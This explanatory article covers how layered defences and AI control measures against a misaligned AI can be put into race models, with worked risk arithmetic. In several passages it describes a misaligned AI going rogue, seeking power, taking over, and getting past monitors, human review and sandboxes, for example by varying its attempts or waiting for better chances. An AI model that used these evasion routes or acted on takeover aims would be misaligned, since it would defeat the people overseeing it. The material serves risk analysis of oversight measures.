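# Layered defences and AI control as partial risk reduction in models of the AI race

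## What layered defences, AI control and race models are

AI control is a set of measures that developers use to try to prevent catastrophe even if an AI system is misaligned, meaning that it pursues aims they did not intend, and works against those measures. Developers usually combine several measures so that harm occurs only if all of them fail, an approach called layered defences or defence in depth. Race models, which come mainly from economics and game theory, are formal models in which competing developers trade off speed against safety.

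An analyst who adds layered defences and AI control to a model of the AI race must decide what monitoring and containment change in it. This is difficult largely because engineers describe a safeguard by what it blocks, while a race model contains probabilities, dates and payoffs. The analyst has to translate one into the other without assuming the answer.

Catastrophe here means an irreversible loss of human control over AI, the event that the economist Li Gan (2026) models in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*. Joe Carlsmith, who wrote a long series of essays on the alignment problem, describes an end state in which AI systems that nobody intended to have power become the dominant actors on the planet, with humans sidelined or dead. This need not happen through a single coordinated takeover. He excludes power that people hand over voluntarily, although he expects such transfers to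 make later power-seeking more effective. The definition limits which evidence an analyst can use. For example, a filter that stops customers from misusing a chatbot may work very well but have little bearing on the probability of losing control of AI.

### Alignment and control

Alignment concerns the aims a system pursues, and control concerns what it is able to do. In *When should we worry about AI power-seeking?*, Carlsmith more exactly distinguishes motivation control, which shapes what an AI agent is motivated to do, from option control, which shapes the options it has.

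Both affect an AI's choice of whether to "go rogue" (to seek power in ways that neither its user nor its designer intended). Carlsmith simplifies this choice into a comparison between the AI's best rogue option and its best alternative. His example is an employee who considers stealing from her company by hacking the payment system. To extend his example, better security lowers her chance of success and a good salary makes honest work more attractive. These are changes to her options, while her conscience and her dislike of failure are part of her motivations. She stays honest if all these factors together favour honesty, so none of them has to be perfect.

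Carlsmith points out that societies both make crime difficult and teach children that it is wrong, and that both affect the crime rate. He thinks that writing on AI has focused too much on two extremes: systems that can be trusted with any amount of power, and restrictions strong enough to hold against arbitrarily bad motivations. Most real-world "alignment" between people has happened between these extremes, and a model of partial protection has to represent the cases in between.

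Definitions of control vary. Option control includes making cooperation more attractive to an AI, whereas AI control usually means only restricting the AI, on the assumption that its motivations are bad. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by more than 100 experts, defines control much more broadly in its glossary, as any ability to influence a system's behaviour in a desired way, including halting it. Two estimates of "how well control works" may therefore be about quite different things.

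Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) puts the two ideas in sequence. The first line of defence is training that aims to produce an aligned model. If that fails, the second is a set of safeguards around the model. For this second line, the developer treats the AI system as an untrusted insider, a computer security term for someone who already works inside an organisation and may be disloyal. This sequence helps modellers separate the chance that a system is misaligned from the chance that a misaligned system causes a catastrophe, which is the chance that control acts on.

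In *Controlling the options AIs can pursue*, Carlsmith explains that an AI's options depend on both its capabilities and its surroundings. Within the surroundings, he distinguishes oversight from fixed barriers, like a prison's guards from its bars. A more capable system may find more options behind the same barriers, so the strength of a defence depends on the system it is used against. Carlsmith considers option control most promising for systems short of superintelligence (AI vastly better than human experts at nearly every cognitive task) and expects that developers of full superintelligence will also need a mature science of motivation control. He adds that restriction "isn't all or nothing", because even a barrier that a superintelligence could get past may change its incentives by making the attempt harder.

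### The usual layers

Access limits confine a system to the data, tools and permissions its task requires. Isolation, or sandboxing, keeps it in a restricted environment, such as one where it cannot post to the internet. Monitoring means that people or software inspect a system's inputs, outputs, internal computations or written-out reasoning for signs of danger. Human review requires a person to approve a consequential action before the system takes it. Shutdown lets operators halt a running system. Response includes reporting an incident, limiting the damage and recovering from it.

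Each defence has a known weakness, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* covers most of them. Isolation is poorly suited to systems that must act directly in the world to be useful. Human review is often impractical when decisions come too fast or in the millions, and reviewers tend to trust AI systems too much. Monitors catch many unintended harms but are less effective against deliberate attempts to defeat them. Response cannot undo an irreversible catastrophe, and it reduces the probability of one only if people act while the loss of control is still partial. If a model includes a larger effect for response, the excess is protection against smaller accidents.

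*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper, Mindermann et al., 2026) sets out a defence-in-depth scheme with four pillars: risk assessment, the development of trustworthy systems, control, and societal resilience. Resilience became a separate pillar in the 2026 edition because a growing number of incidents had shown that prevention was not enough. The pillars are areas of research, so an analyst would be wrong to model them as four barriers. Risk assessment, for example, removes danger only when it leads someone to change a decision.

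The definition of defence in depth in the glossary of the *International AI Safety Report 2026* also requires the safeguards to be independent, so that others remain when one fails. Whether they are independent is an empirical question, and drawing the layers as separate boxes does not answer it.

Even when a good safeguard exists, developers may not use it. The same report notes that adoption and implementation vary between developers and settings. This matters a great deal in a race, because safeguards require money, computing power and time, and competitors choose how far to adopt them.

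### Race models, binary and graded

In a race model, two or more developers usually compete for a prize for reaching some level of capability first, and each chooses how much effort to divert from speed to safety. The modeller then looks for an equilibrium, a set of choices in which no developer would gain by changing only its own. Gan names several such models, including work by Armstrong and colleagues (2016), in which the rival is a strategic player. His own model follows only one laboratory and represents the rival's pursuit as a fixed limit on delay. Strictly speaking, it is a model of development under competitive pressure rather than a race model. It is useful here because it describes the danger in much more detail than a race model needs.

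Race models can represent safety in two ways. In a binary model, a system is either safe or unsafe. In a graded model, the probability of catastrophe varies continuously with the safety measures. A binary model can include the probability that a system turns out to be safe, but it cannot represent safeguards that make an unsafe system less likely to cause a catastrophe.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that developers have a 40 percent chance of producing an aligned system, and that a misaligned system without restraints always causes a catastrophe. The risk of catastrophe is then 60 percent. If defences prevent catastrophe in half of the cases where the system is misaligned, a graded model gives a risk of 30 percent. A binary model in which "safe" means "aligned" still gives 60 percent, and in it the defences use up resources without reducing risk. An analyst could fix this by redefining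 "safe" as "aligned or successfully contained", but would then have to revisit every assumption about how research effort produces safety, because containment and alignment need different work and may take different amounts of time.

Whether a model treats safety as all-or-nothing or as a matter of degree also affects what its developers do. If only complete safety counts and a developer can't achieve it before the rival arrives, protection has no benefit in the model, so the developer's best choice is to add none. If safety is a matter of degree, the developer can weigh each additional protection against the delay it causes.

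There is a serious case for the binary treatment at the top of the capability range. Much of the classic literature considers a superintelligent agent with a decisive strategic advantage, Bostrom's term for enough of a lead to achieve complete world domination. If such an agent can take over easily and by many routes, closing some of them hardly matters. Carlsmith finds this "disturbingly plausible" if capabilities escalate very fast, but he does not think it obvious, because the first superintelligence will arrive in a world that somewhat weaker AI systems have already changed, and some of those systems may be working to contain it. If he is right, the binary model approximates the extreme case but poorly describes the months before it, when monitoring and containment have the best chance of helping.

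### Hazard and probability

A graded model needs a quantity for the defences to reduce. A convenient one is the hazard rate, which is the chance of catastrophe per month at a given moment, provided that none has happened yet. Adding up the hazard rate over a period gives the cumulative hazard, H, and the probability of catastrophe during that period is 1 - e^(-H), where e is about 2.718.

In Gan's example, a hazard of 1 percent a month for a year gives H = 0.12 and a probability of catastrophe within the year of about 11 percent. The probability is slightly below 12 percent because the later months add risk only if the earlier ones passed without catastrophe. The gap between H and the probability is much wider at higher levels. The AI Futures Project judges the probability to be 75 percent for a full-speed takeoff, the period from AI that fully automates coding to AI that surpasses top experts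 at nearly all cognitive work. That corresponds to H = ln 4, or about 1.386. If spread evenly over the 18 months the group expects the takeoff to last, the hazard would be about 7.7 percent a month.

Suppose defences leave only a fraction m of the hazard, called the remaining fraction. The table applies three successive halvings to Gan's two starting points. All rows after the first are illustrations.

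| Remaining fraction (m) | H, starting at 1.386 | Probability | H, starting at 0.12 | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.386 | 75% | 0.120 | 11.3% |
| 0.5 | 0.693 | 50% | 0.060 | 5.8% |
| 0.25 | 0.347 | 29% | 0.030 | 3.0% |
| 0.125 | 0.173 | 16% | 0.015 | 1.5% |

On the right, halving the hazard almost halves the probability, but on the left the first halving lowers it only from 75 percent to 50, a reduction of a third. This is because H is the number of catastrophes one would expect if the world could suffer more than one. When H is 1.386, some of those catastrophes would come after the first, so part of the initial reduction in hazard goes to preventing repeats, which doesn't lower the probability of having at least one.

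Multiplying the hazard H by m raises the chance of getting through unharmed, e^(-H), to the power m, so a starting probability of harm P becomes 1 - (1 - P)^m, not mP. For example, if defences remove 80 percent of the hazard (m = 0.2) and the starting probability is 75 percent, the new probability is about 24 percent. Multiplying 75 percent by 0.2 would give 15 percent, which overstates how much the defences help. This error is largest when the starting risk is high.

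The claim that a safeguard "cuts risk by 80 percent" is therefore ambiguous, because "risk" could mean the hazard or the probability. Cutting the probability by 80 percent, from 75 percent to 15, would require H to fall to about 0.16, so the defences would have to remove about 88 percent of the hazard.

### State hazard and step hazard

How slowing down affects risk depends on where the danger comes from. The EA Forum's *State vs. step risk* credits Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* with the distinction between state risks and step risks. A state risk comes from being in a certain condition and grows with the time spent in it. Asteroids are the standard example, since a collision by 2030 is more likely than one by 2029. A step risk comes from moving into a new condition, and its size generally does not depend on how long the move takes.

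Earlier work usually treated AI purely as a step hazard. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) models the creation of the first artificial superintelligence as a single spike of danger, after which the total risk stops rising, either because the catastrophe has happened or because the new system can prevent all others. Gan includes both state and step hazards during the takeoff period. State hazard is the danger from having a system of a given capability in use. For example, a company that runs the same model for twelve months gives it twice as many chances to do harm as one that runs it for six. Step hazard is the danger from training a stronger system with unknown properties, and it grows with the capability gained, regardless of how quickly the developer gains it. Gan compares the two to a mountain expedition, where each day spent high up is dangerous and so is each stretch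 climbed.

Gan's version suits the analysis of defences better, because developers already use capable systems for long periods before anything like a final step. It assumes that haste does not in itself make a step more dangerous, which some will dispute. Gan instead accounts for the value of extra time through safety knowledge (S), the accumulated results of safety research, which lower the hazard of every later system.

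Slowing down without learning anything then raises the probability of catastrophe. Suppose a system in use carries a state hazard of 0.02 a month and the whole climb in capability carries a step hazard of 0.50. Over 18 months, H is 0.86 and the probability of catastrophe is 58 percent. If the same climb takes 30 months, H is 1.10 and the probability is 67 percent. A full pause stops the step hazard while it lasts, but the state hazard continues as long as people keep using the systems they have.

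Defences can affect state hazard and step hazard by different amounts. Monitoring a deployed model mostly affects state hazard, while isolating a new model during training and first tests affects step hazard. In the 18-month illustration, defences with m = 0.2 on state hazard alone lower the probability from 58 percent to 44 percent. With m = 0.2 on both hazards, it falls to 16 percent.

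## How a race model can represent safety

An analyst who knows that a safeguard halves the hazard must still decide which quantity in the race model to change. Published models represent safety in at least four ways. They differ mainly in whether there is no danger below some level of capability, and in what a developer gives up to be safer.

### A threshold

Carlsmith has a toy model with two quantities for each developer. The capability frontier is the most powerful system the developer has built or deployed so far. The safety range is the most powerful system it could build or deploy safely. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, state the rule exactly: a developer deploys AI safely if and only if its safety range is above its capability frontier. With R for the safety range and F for the frontier:

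safe if R > F, otherwise unsafe

Carlsmith lists three things that help keep F below R. Safety progress raises R, risk evaluation estimates where R and F are, and capability restraint stops the developer from raising F too far. He compares them to the heat lamp, weak flashlight and patience that explorers need in a cave with patches of toxic slime. The lamp removes the slime, the flashlight shows where it is, and patience keeps the explorers still until the lamp has worked. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out that risk evaluation is of little use without restraint. A developer that cannot hold back because of competition gains little by learning that its next system is unsafe.

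Control counts as safety progress in this model. Carlsmith includes restrictions on an AI's options for rogue behaviour among the things that expand the safety range, whether they apply to the AI's immediate surroundings or harden the wider world. An analyst can therefore represent a new monitor only by raising R.

The model does not specify how far the analyst should raise the safety range. Carlsmith notes that safe deployment "isn't a binary" and that the model works for any fixed standard, such as a given probability of failure. With a fixed standard, the analyst can convert a reduction in hazard into an increase in the safety range. Suppose, for example, that the hazard grows exponentially with capability F, as h0 × e^(bF), and that "safe" means a hazard of at most c. The safety range is then ln(c/h0)/b, and defences that leave a fraction m of the hazard raise it by ln(1/m)/b. If the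 hazard doubles with each unit of capability, a measure that halves it raises the safety range by one unit.

### One survival probability

The best-known race model is that of Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, the original version of the 2016 article that Gan cites. Several teams compete to build the first AI, which the model assumes will be very powerful. Each team's capability c is a random number between 0 and μ (mu), and each team chooses a safety level s between 0, for no precautions, and 1, for total safety. Its score is:

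score = c - s

The team with the highest score builds its AI first, then succeeds with probability s or causes a disaster with probability 1 - s. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) restates the scoring rule in the same form.

Each unit of safety therefore reduces a team's speed by one unit. Suppose two teams with capabilities of 0.9 and 0.7 both choose s = 0.5. The stronger team wins by 0.4 to 0.2, and the chance of disaster is 50 percent. The weaker team could win instead by cutting its safety to just under 0.3, which would push the chance of disaster above 70 percent. When μ is large, gaps in capability tend to be large too, so a team gains less by cutting safety.

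Success is worth 1 to the winner, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. A rival's success is worth 1 - e to a team, where e is enmity. At e = 0 a team does not care who wins, and at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

The single number s thus fixes both the chance of survival and the price of safety in lost speed. A control measure affects both, but there is no reason to expect it to do so in the model's fixed proportion. A monitor might add a lot of protection and slow the team very little. An analyst can separate the two effects by keeping s for the precautions already in the model, writing z for the speed that the control measure costs, and writing q for the winner's chance of avoiding disaster:

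score = c - s - z, and q = s^m

This extends the original model, which is the special case where m = 1 and z = 0. The exponent comes from multiplying a hazard by m, as described earlier.

When s = 0, the extension gives q = 0 however good the control measure is, even though control is meant for the case in which other precautions have failed. An analyst can represent that case with q = s + (1 - s)v, where v is the chance that control prevents a disaster that would otherwise have happened. If s = 0.25, halving the hazard under the extension raises the chance of survival to 0.5, while preventing half of all disasters under the second formula raises it to 0.625. The analyst has to know which of these two effects the evidence for a safeguard supports.

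Neither version includes time. The winner faces a single draw, so a safeguard that works for a month looks the same as one that works for a year.

### A threshold with graded danger above it

The economists Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, keep a threshold but let the danger vary above it. Two firms each choose a development speed at every moment, from 0 for pausing to 1 for racing. The frontier A is the higher of the two firms' capabilities. The safety threshold X, which could stand for the state of alignment research or for how well institutions have prepared, rises at a fixed speed g between 0 and 1. The danger depends only on D = A - X, the distance of the frontier above the threshold:

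hazard = 0 if D ≤ 0

hazard = λ0 + φ(D) if D > 0

The constant λ0 (lambda-zero) is the jump in the hazard when the frontier crosses the threshold, and it may be zero. The function φ (phi) is the part of the hazard that depends on the distance D. It starts at zero, never falls as D grows, and is concave, so each further unit of distance adds no more hazard than the one before. A disaster permanently ends the profits of both firms, whichever is ahead.

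This is purely a state hazard, so if the leader pauses above the threshold, the danger continues until safety catches up, which takes D/g units of time.

An analyst could represent a control measure in this model by multiplying the hazard above the line by m, or by raising X, which is the counterpart of raising R in Carlsmith's model. Suppose, with invented numbers, that λ0 is 1 percent a month and φ(D) adds 2 percent a month for each unit of distance. At D = 2 the hazard is 5 percent a month. Halving it gives 2.5 percent, while raising X by one unit gives 3 percent. At D = 0.5 the hazard is 2 percent a month. Halving it gives 1 percent, while raising X by one unit removes the hazard.

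The choice between multiplying the hazard by m and raising X would matter less if the hazard grew exponentially, since raising X by ln(1/m)/b would have the same effect above the new X as multiplying by m. With a concave φ, the two are different assumptions. Multiplying by m better represents a monitor that stops a roughly constant share of dangerous actions. Raising X implies that the monitor makes some dangerous systems perfectly safe, which is a much stronger claim.

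Firms in this model cannot trade speed or profits for safety. X rises at the same speed whatever they do, so a control measure has no downside for the firms that use it unless the analyst also lowers their speed or profits.

### A scaled hazard

Gan has no line below which danger disappears. His hazard rate is:

hazard = [h(F) + k(F) × pace] × e^(-S)

The table explains the symbols and gives their values in his main scenario. He fits these values to the AI Futures Project's judgments and does not present them as estimates.

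| Symbol | Meaning | In Gan's full-speed scenario |
|---|---|---|
| F | Capability of the frontier, from 0 at the start of the takeoff period to 1 at its end | Passes one half only after 15 of the 18 months |
| h(F) | State hazard per month, before any safety knowledge | Rises from 0.00235 to 2.82 |
| k(F) | Step hazard per unit of capability gained, before any safety knowledge | Contributes as much hazard as h(F) at every date |
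| pace | Capability gained per month | Rises 28-fold |
| S | Safety knowledge, starting from 0 | Grows by 0.086 a month |

Multiplying k(F) by the pace converts step hazard into a monthly rate. Gan measures safety knowledge, S, by the protection it gives, so adding ln 2 (about 0.693) to S halves the hazard at any given capability and pace. With research at the usual level, S grows by 0.086 a month, and each month of research removes 8.3 percent of the hazard of every later system. Even so, the hazard at full speed rises from 0.0047 a month to 1.20 a month. A hazard can exceed 1 because it is a rate, not a probability. At a constant 1.20, the probability of catastrophe within one month would be about 70 percent.

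In this model, a laboratory divides its computing power among customers, capability research and safety research, so any computing power a defence uses must come from one of these. In Gan's companion paper, the pace results from a race among laboratories, so the scaled form is not limited to a single developer.

### The same measure in all four models

Suppose that in Carlsmith's model the frontier is three units above the safety range, and the hazard doubles with each unit. A control measure that halves the hazard and requires no resources raises the safety range by one unit. The frontier is still two units above it, so the developer is still unsafe, and the model shows no improvement even though the hazard has halved. If the frontier had been only half a unit above the safety range, the same measure would have changed "unsafe" to "safe".

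In the model of Armstrong and colleagues, a winner with safety level s = 0.25 has a 75 percent chance of causing a disaster. If a defence cuts that chance to 50 percent and the analyst represents this by raising s to 0.5, the original scoring rule also lowers the team's score by 0.25. The team may then lose the race, and its protection would have no effect because only the winner's safety matters.

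In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a measure that halves the hazard helps only above the threshold, because the hazard is already zero at or below it. With the invented hazard from before and g = 0.5, a firm that starts at the threshold and races for 12 months builds up a cumulative hazard of 0.84, which gives a 57 percent probability of disaster. Halving the hazard lowers this probability to 34 percent.

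In Gan's scenario, the measure lowers the probability from 75 percent to 50 percent, as already calculated, if it halves both kinds of hazard throughout the takeoff period. If it halves only the state hazard, which is half of the total, the probability falls to about 65 percent.

| Model | How danger depends on safety | Effect of halving the hazard | Price of safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carlsmith | Safe only if R > F | None, unless R passes F | Not specified |
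| Armstrong and colleagues | Winner survives with probability s | s rises from 0.25 to 0.5 | Speed, one for one |
| Fudenberg and Koh | No hazard up to the threshold, λ0 + φ(D) above it | Risk falls only above the threshold | None |
| Gan | e^(-S) scales state and step hazard | 75 percent falls to 50 | Computing power |

These figures assume that the measure applies to the entire hazard. If each of the three frontier companies in Gan's scenario contributed a third of the hazard and only one adopted the measure, the total hazard would fall by a sixth, and the probability of catastrophe would be about 68.5 percent. An analyst who applies evidence from one laboratory to the whole industry's hazard overstates the benefit.

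### Whether control needs its own factor

The simplest way to put the measure into Gan's equation is to add ln 2 to safety knowledge. The alternative is to give control a separate factor, the remaining fraction m:

hazard = [h(F) + k(F) × pace] × e^(-S) × m

The factor m is this reference's own construction. It appears neither in Gan's paper nor in any of the other three models.

The two methods are equivalent as long as m is constant, because adding ln 2 to S has the same effect as setting m to 0.5. They differ once the systems or the defences change.

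Research results carry over to later systems, and in Gan's main scenario they never lose their value. This is plausible for an insight into why training produces bad aims, but much less so for a monitor, which developers may have tuned to one system and which gives no protection once it is switched off. If a monitor halved the hazard only until capability reached the midpoint of the climb, the probability of catastrophe would fall to 70 percent instead of 50, because three quarters of the danger comes after that point. An analyst who added the monitor to S would get 50 percent and might not notice that this figure assumes the monitor's protection lasts for the whole climb.

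Treating control as a separate factor also lets a model represent competition between control and research for resources. Gan's full-speed laboratory gives 45 percent of its computing power to customers, 50 percent to capability research and 5 percent to safety research. As an illustration built on Gan's equations, suppose that monitoring takes 5 percent of the total and halves the hazard. If that share comes from customers, the probability of catastrophe falls to 50 percent, as before. If it comes from safety research, knowledge grows only half as fast, since Gan assumes that half of its growth needs no dedicated computing power. By the end of the takeoff period, this slower growth has cancelled almost all of the benefit of monitoring, and the probability of catastrophe is still about 75 percent. This trade-off is hard to express if one variable represents both monitoring and the research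 it replaces.

When a defence affects the two kinds of hazard differently, the factor can also be split in two, so that the bracket becomes m1 × h(F) + m2 × k(F) × pace. Safety knowledge cannot affect the two kinds differently in Gan's equation, because e^(-S) scales both parts equally.

The strongest reason to do without m is that Gan already has a way to make protection fade. In an extended version of the model, knowledge loses value as capability advances:

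growth of S = σ(F) × y - d × pace × S

Here σ(F) is the monthly yield of safety research at its usual share of computing power, y adjusts that yield when the share changes, and d sets the rate of loss. With d = ln 2, half of the knowledge remains after F rises from 0 to 1. If the ln 2 that represents the monitor faded in this way and nothing else in the scenario changed, the probability of catastrophe would be about 59 percent, between the two extremes above. An analyst who thinks control fades gradually could use this equation and leave m out.

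That solution has two problems. First, all the knowledge in S fades at the same rate, so research loses value as fast as monitoring does. The analyst could split S in two, but the second part would just be m under another name. Second, the knowledge fades only when capability advances. A developer that stops paying for human review while its models stay the same loses protection at once, and the equation has no term for that.

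A more serious objection is that m adds another unmeasured number to a model that already has one. As Gan says, nobody has measured the productivity of safety research in units of hazard. Adding m could also cause double counting. Gan chooses the growth rate of S so that a 12-month pause lowers the probability of catastrophe from 75 percent to 40 percent. The 40 percent is the AI Futures Project's judgment for a regime in which outside assessors estimate each company's risk and the government caps it. Companies in such a regime would presumably rely partly on monitoring and containment to stay under the cap. If so, Gan's fit already includes some of the effect of control in the effect of research, and multiplying by m would count it again.

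It is similarly unclear which defences the starting figure of 75 percent includes, because laboratories racing at full speed would still have some safeguards. So m = 1 should stand for the defences already included, and only additional ones should lower m.

Research and control also overlap in practice. A better method for finding a monitor's blind spots belongs in S because it is a research result that may help with every later monitor, while the monitor running this month belongs in m. Some cases will be hard to place, but on balance the separate factor is worth having. The analyst then has to state how long a protection lasts and what it costs, the two respects in which control and research differ most.

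### The case for thresholds

Threshold models are still useful, mainly because they are tractable. Fudenberg and Koh reduce the danger to a single distance, D, and choose a formula for profits under which the advancing threshold is the only thing that changes the game over time. They can then work out when two firms that react to each other at every moment would race and when they would hold back. Gan's description of the danger is much richer, but his model has no strategic rival. Someone mainly interested in strategy may reasonably prefer the cruder account of safety.

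Thresholds also fit the view that partial safety fails against a much stronger system. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum write that most researchers accept that control methods work only over a limited range of capability. They say the same of most current alignment techniques, including reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's ratings of its answers. If every available method stops working at some level of capability, that level may matter more than the percentage of hazard the method removes below it.

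Speed strengthens this argument. Gan's equations imply that at full speed the hazard roughly doubles in the last two weeks of the takeoff period. A measure that halves the hazard then only returns it to its level of two weeks earlier. A developer that used the extra protection to justify continuing would be back at the old level of danger almost immediately. To that developer, the measure would look much like a small shift in a threshold.

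But a defence with a limited range can still fail gradually. A monitor could go from stopping nine dangerous actions in ten to stopping eight, then five, as the systems it watches improve. Carlsmith notes that his diagram leaves out differing probabilities of risk, among other complexities. Fudenberg and Koh allow λ0 to be zero, in which case the hazard rises continuously from zero as the frontier passes the threshold.

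With the scaled form, an analyst who expects defences to collapse at a certain capability level can let m rise steeply to 1 at that point, and one who expects a slow decline can let m rise gradually. A strict threshold can represent only the collapse, so a modeller who uses one is assuming that defences fail suddenly, even if they chose it for convenience.

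## Combining several layers into one estimate

An analyst normally starts with a list of safeguards and has to derive the remaining fraction m from it. This requires multiplying failure probabilities along the chain of events leading to catastrophe, allowing for repeated attempts, and working out how much of the total hazard the safeguards cover. Published work offers little help with the values. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) says that "everyone recommends layers and nobody says what a layer is worth". The failure rates in the AI safeguard examples below are therefore invented.

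### Step 1: multiply along the chain

Safety engineers have two standard ways of drawing such a chain. An event tree starts from an initiating event and branches at each safeguard, depending on whether it works. A fault tree starts from the accident and works backwards to the combinations of failures that could cause it. In *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) credit the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's 1975 Reactor Safety Study with the first large-scale use of both. They warn that this classical approach assumes engineers can list in advance the ways a system may fail, an assumption poorly suited to AI systems working in open-ended environments.

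In AI control, a misaligned system might attempt something that would permanently end human control. The attempt succeeds only if isolation fails to contain it, the monitor fails to flag it and the human reviewer fails to stop it. If each layer fails 20 percent of the time, independently of the others, the attempt succeeds with probability 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.008, or 0.8 percent.

Layers are attractive mainly because the failure probabilities of independent layers multiply. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) compares one technique that fails with probability 0.01 with a set of independent techniques that each fail with probability 0.1. Ten of the weaker techniques would all fail in only one in ten billion cases.

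If each layer has a chance p of failing, the chance of harm is p^N, because harm requires all N layers to fail. It is easy to write (1 - p)^N by mistake, which is the chance that all N layers hold. For the three layers above, the correct formula gives 0.8 percent and the wrong one gives 51.2 percent. The mistake can go unnoticed because both results shrink as the analyst adds layers, but the wrong formula also gives a lower risk when each layer is more likely to fail.

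Each probability in the product must be conditional, that is, the chance that a layer fails given that every earlier layer has failed. Suppose the reviewer sees only the actions that the monitor flags. The reviewer might miss 20 percent of dangerous actions in a separate test, but it fails every time the monitor misses an action because it never sees that action. The chance that an attempt gets through is then 0.2 × 0.2 × 1, or 4 percent, five times the first answer.

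The same problem can arise in a chemical plant. *The Digital Divide in Process Safety* (2023) multiplies failure probabilities for four protections to get one accident in ten million: the control system (0.01), operator intervention (0.1), an automatic safety system (0.01) and manual shutdown (0.01). But operator intervention and manual shutdown both rely on people, possibly the same people. If half of the operators who failed to intervene also failed to shut the plant down, the result would be five in a million, which is 50 times higher.

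In *Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction*, Cotton-Barratt, Daniel and Sandberg multiply the chance that a risk causes a catastrophe, the chance that the catastrophe becomes global, and the chance that a global catastrophe causes extinction. The second and third factors are by definition conditional on the step before. Halving any factor halves the product, whatever the factor's starting size, so they advise comparing how many times each one could be halved. They note that a factor close to 100 percent may be very hard to halve. In the example above, further training of the reviewer would achieve nothing, because the reviewer's conditional failure rate is 100 percent until someone changes what the reviewer sees.

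Analysts must judge how finely to divide the chain. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, split a step until an expert could estimate each part. They leave out steps that the attacker does not strictly need and steps that fail in the same ways as an earlier step. Their chains describe attacks, mostly on computer networks, so a step that succeeds for the attacker corresponds to a layer that fails. Similar repetition in a list of safeguards makes the estimated risk too low. For example, an analyst who lists one monitor twice, once for reading inputs and once for reading outputs, may multiply by its failure rate twice even when the same blind spot affects both.

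Even when the probabilities are conditional, their product holds only for a given adversary. OscarD (2025), in *When is defense in depth unhelpful?*, argues that an attacker above some level of ability may get past any number of weaker layers with very little extra effort, in which case one very strong layer would be more useful. A sufficiently powerful misaligned AI might defeat every layer at once. But it may not know all the defences it faces, and finding out could set off an alarm. An estimate that assumes the layers are independent therefore needs a separate correction.

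### Step 2: count the attempts

A chance of 0.8 percent is reassuring if the system tries once. If s is the chance that one attempt succeeds, the chance of at least one success in N independent attempts is:

1 - (1 - s)^N

With s = 0.008 and 100 attempts, this is 55 percent.

Murray and colleagues separate the frequency of attacks from their chance of success. For deliberate misuse, they further divide frequency into the number of attackers and the number of attempts each one makes. The counterpart in AI control would be the number of copies of a system in use and the number of attempts each copy makes.

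Attempts count separately only if they differ. Lohn (2025), in *Defending Against Intelligent Attackers at Large Scales*, points out that today's self-spreading malicious programs usually all fail or all succeed against a given target, because every copy does the same thing. If one attempt has about a 0.8 percent chance of success, a hundred copies of an AI system trying the same idea may have little more than that chance between them, while a hundred different ideas have a 55 percent chance that at least one succeeds.

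Lohn's main result favours the defender. When the chance of a breach is small, each extra independent layer multiplies the number of attempts an attacker needs by one over that layer's failure rate. A fourth layer that fails 20 percent of the time would therefore offset a fivefold increase in attempts. Ten layers can each fail up to 43 percent of the time and still keep the chance of a breach in five attempts to about one in a thousand.

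The number of attempts may also depend on the defences. Murray and colleagues do not model this link, but they observe that more attackers could be expected to try when success is more likely. An AI system that weighs its chances might respond to better defences by making fewer attempts, which would reduce the risk, or by waiting for a better opportunity, which would make the attempts it does make more likely to succeed.

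### Detection and withdrawal

So far a failed attempt has had no consequences for the system that made it. Suppose now that half of all attempts end with the developer detecting them and withdrawing the system from use. Of every 1,000 attempts, 8 succeed, 500 end in withdrawal and 492 fail unnoticed, after which the system can try again. The eventual chance of success is the sum of succeeding on the first attempt, on the second after one unnoticed failure, and so on:

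0.008 × (1 + 0.492 + 0.492² + ...) = 0.008 / 0.508

This is about 1.6 percent, however many attempts the system would like to make. The table shows how the chance depends on withdrawal.

| Attempts the system would make | No withdrawal | 5% of attempts end in withdrawal | 50% end in withdrawal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8% | 0.8% | 0.8% |
| 10 | 7.7% | 6.2% | 1.6% |
| 100 | 55% | 13.8% | 1.6% |
| 1,000 | 99.97% | 13.8% | 1.6% |

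Detecting attempts and withdrawing the system can reduce risk as much as adding another blocking layer. Without withdrawal, a fourth layer that fails 20 percent of the time would cut the chance of at least one success in 100 attempts from 55 percent to about 15 percent. Catching only one attempt in twenty, and withdrawing the system when that happens, would reduce the chance slightly more. When successes are much rarer than withdrawals, the eventual chance of a success is roughly the success rate divided by the withdrawal rate, so doubling the withdrawal rate lowers it about as much as halving the success rate.

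These estimates depend on people acting on what they detect. If a monitor catches half of all attempts but the developer withdraws the system after only one catch in ten, only 5 percent of attempts lead to withdrawal, and the chance over 100 attempts is back to 13.8 percent. Delay also raises the risk. If the system could make ten more attempts between detection and withdrawal, the eventual chance would rise from 1.6 percent to about 9 percent. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues recommend shortening this delay by keeping response teams ready and writing plans that people can carry out quickly. They add that the emergency must not disable the response. For example, plans for dealing with a power cut should not be stored on computers.

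The developer also has to fix whatever gave the withdrawn system its bad aims. If every replacement has the same aims, each carries its own 1.6 percent risk, and the total risk over ten replacements is about 15 percent.

An essay on Anthropic's Alignment Science blog proposes that developers of early artificial general intelligence use many largely independent lines of defence, so that they can catch a misaligned system early and correct course even if nobody has solved alignment. In Lohn's terms, this is closer to a delay strategy than to a blockade, which needs at least one defence to hold. A delay strategy can work even if every defence eventually fails, as long as each one slows the attacker enough for the defender to find and remove it.

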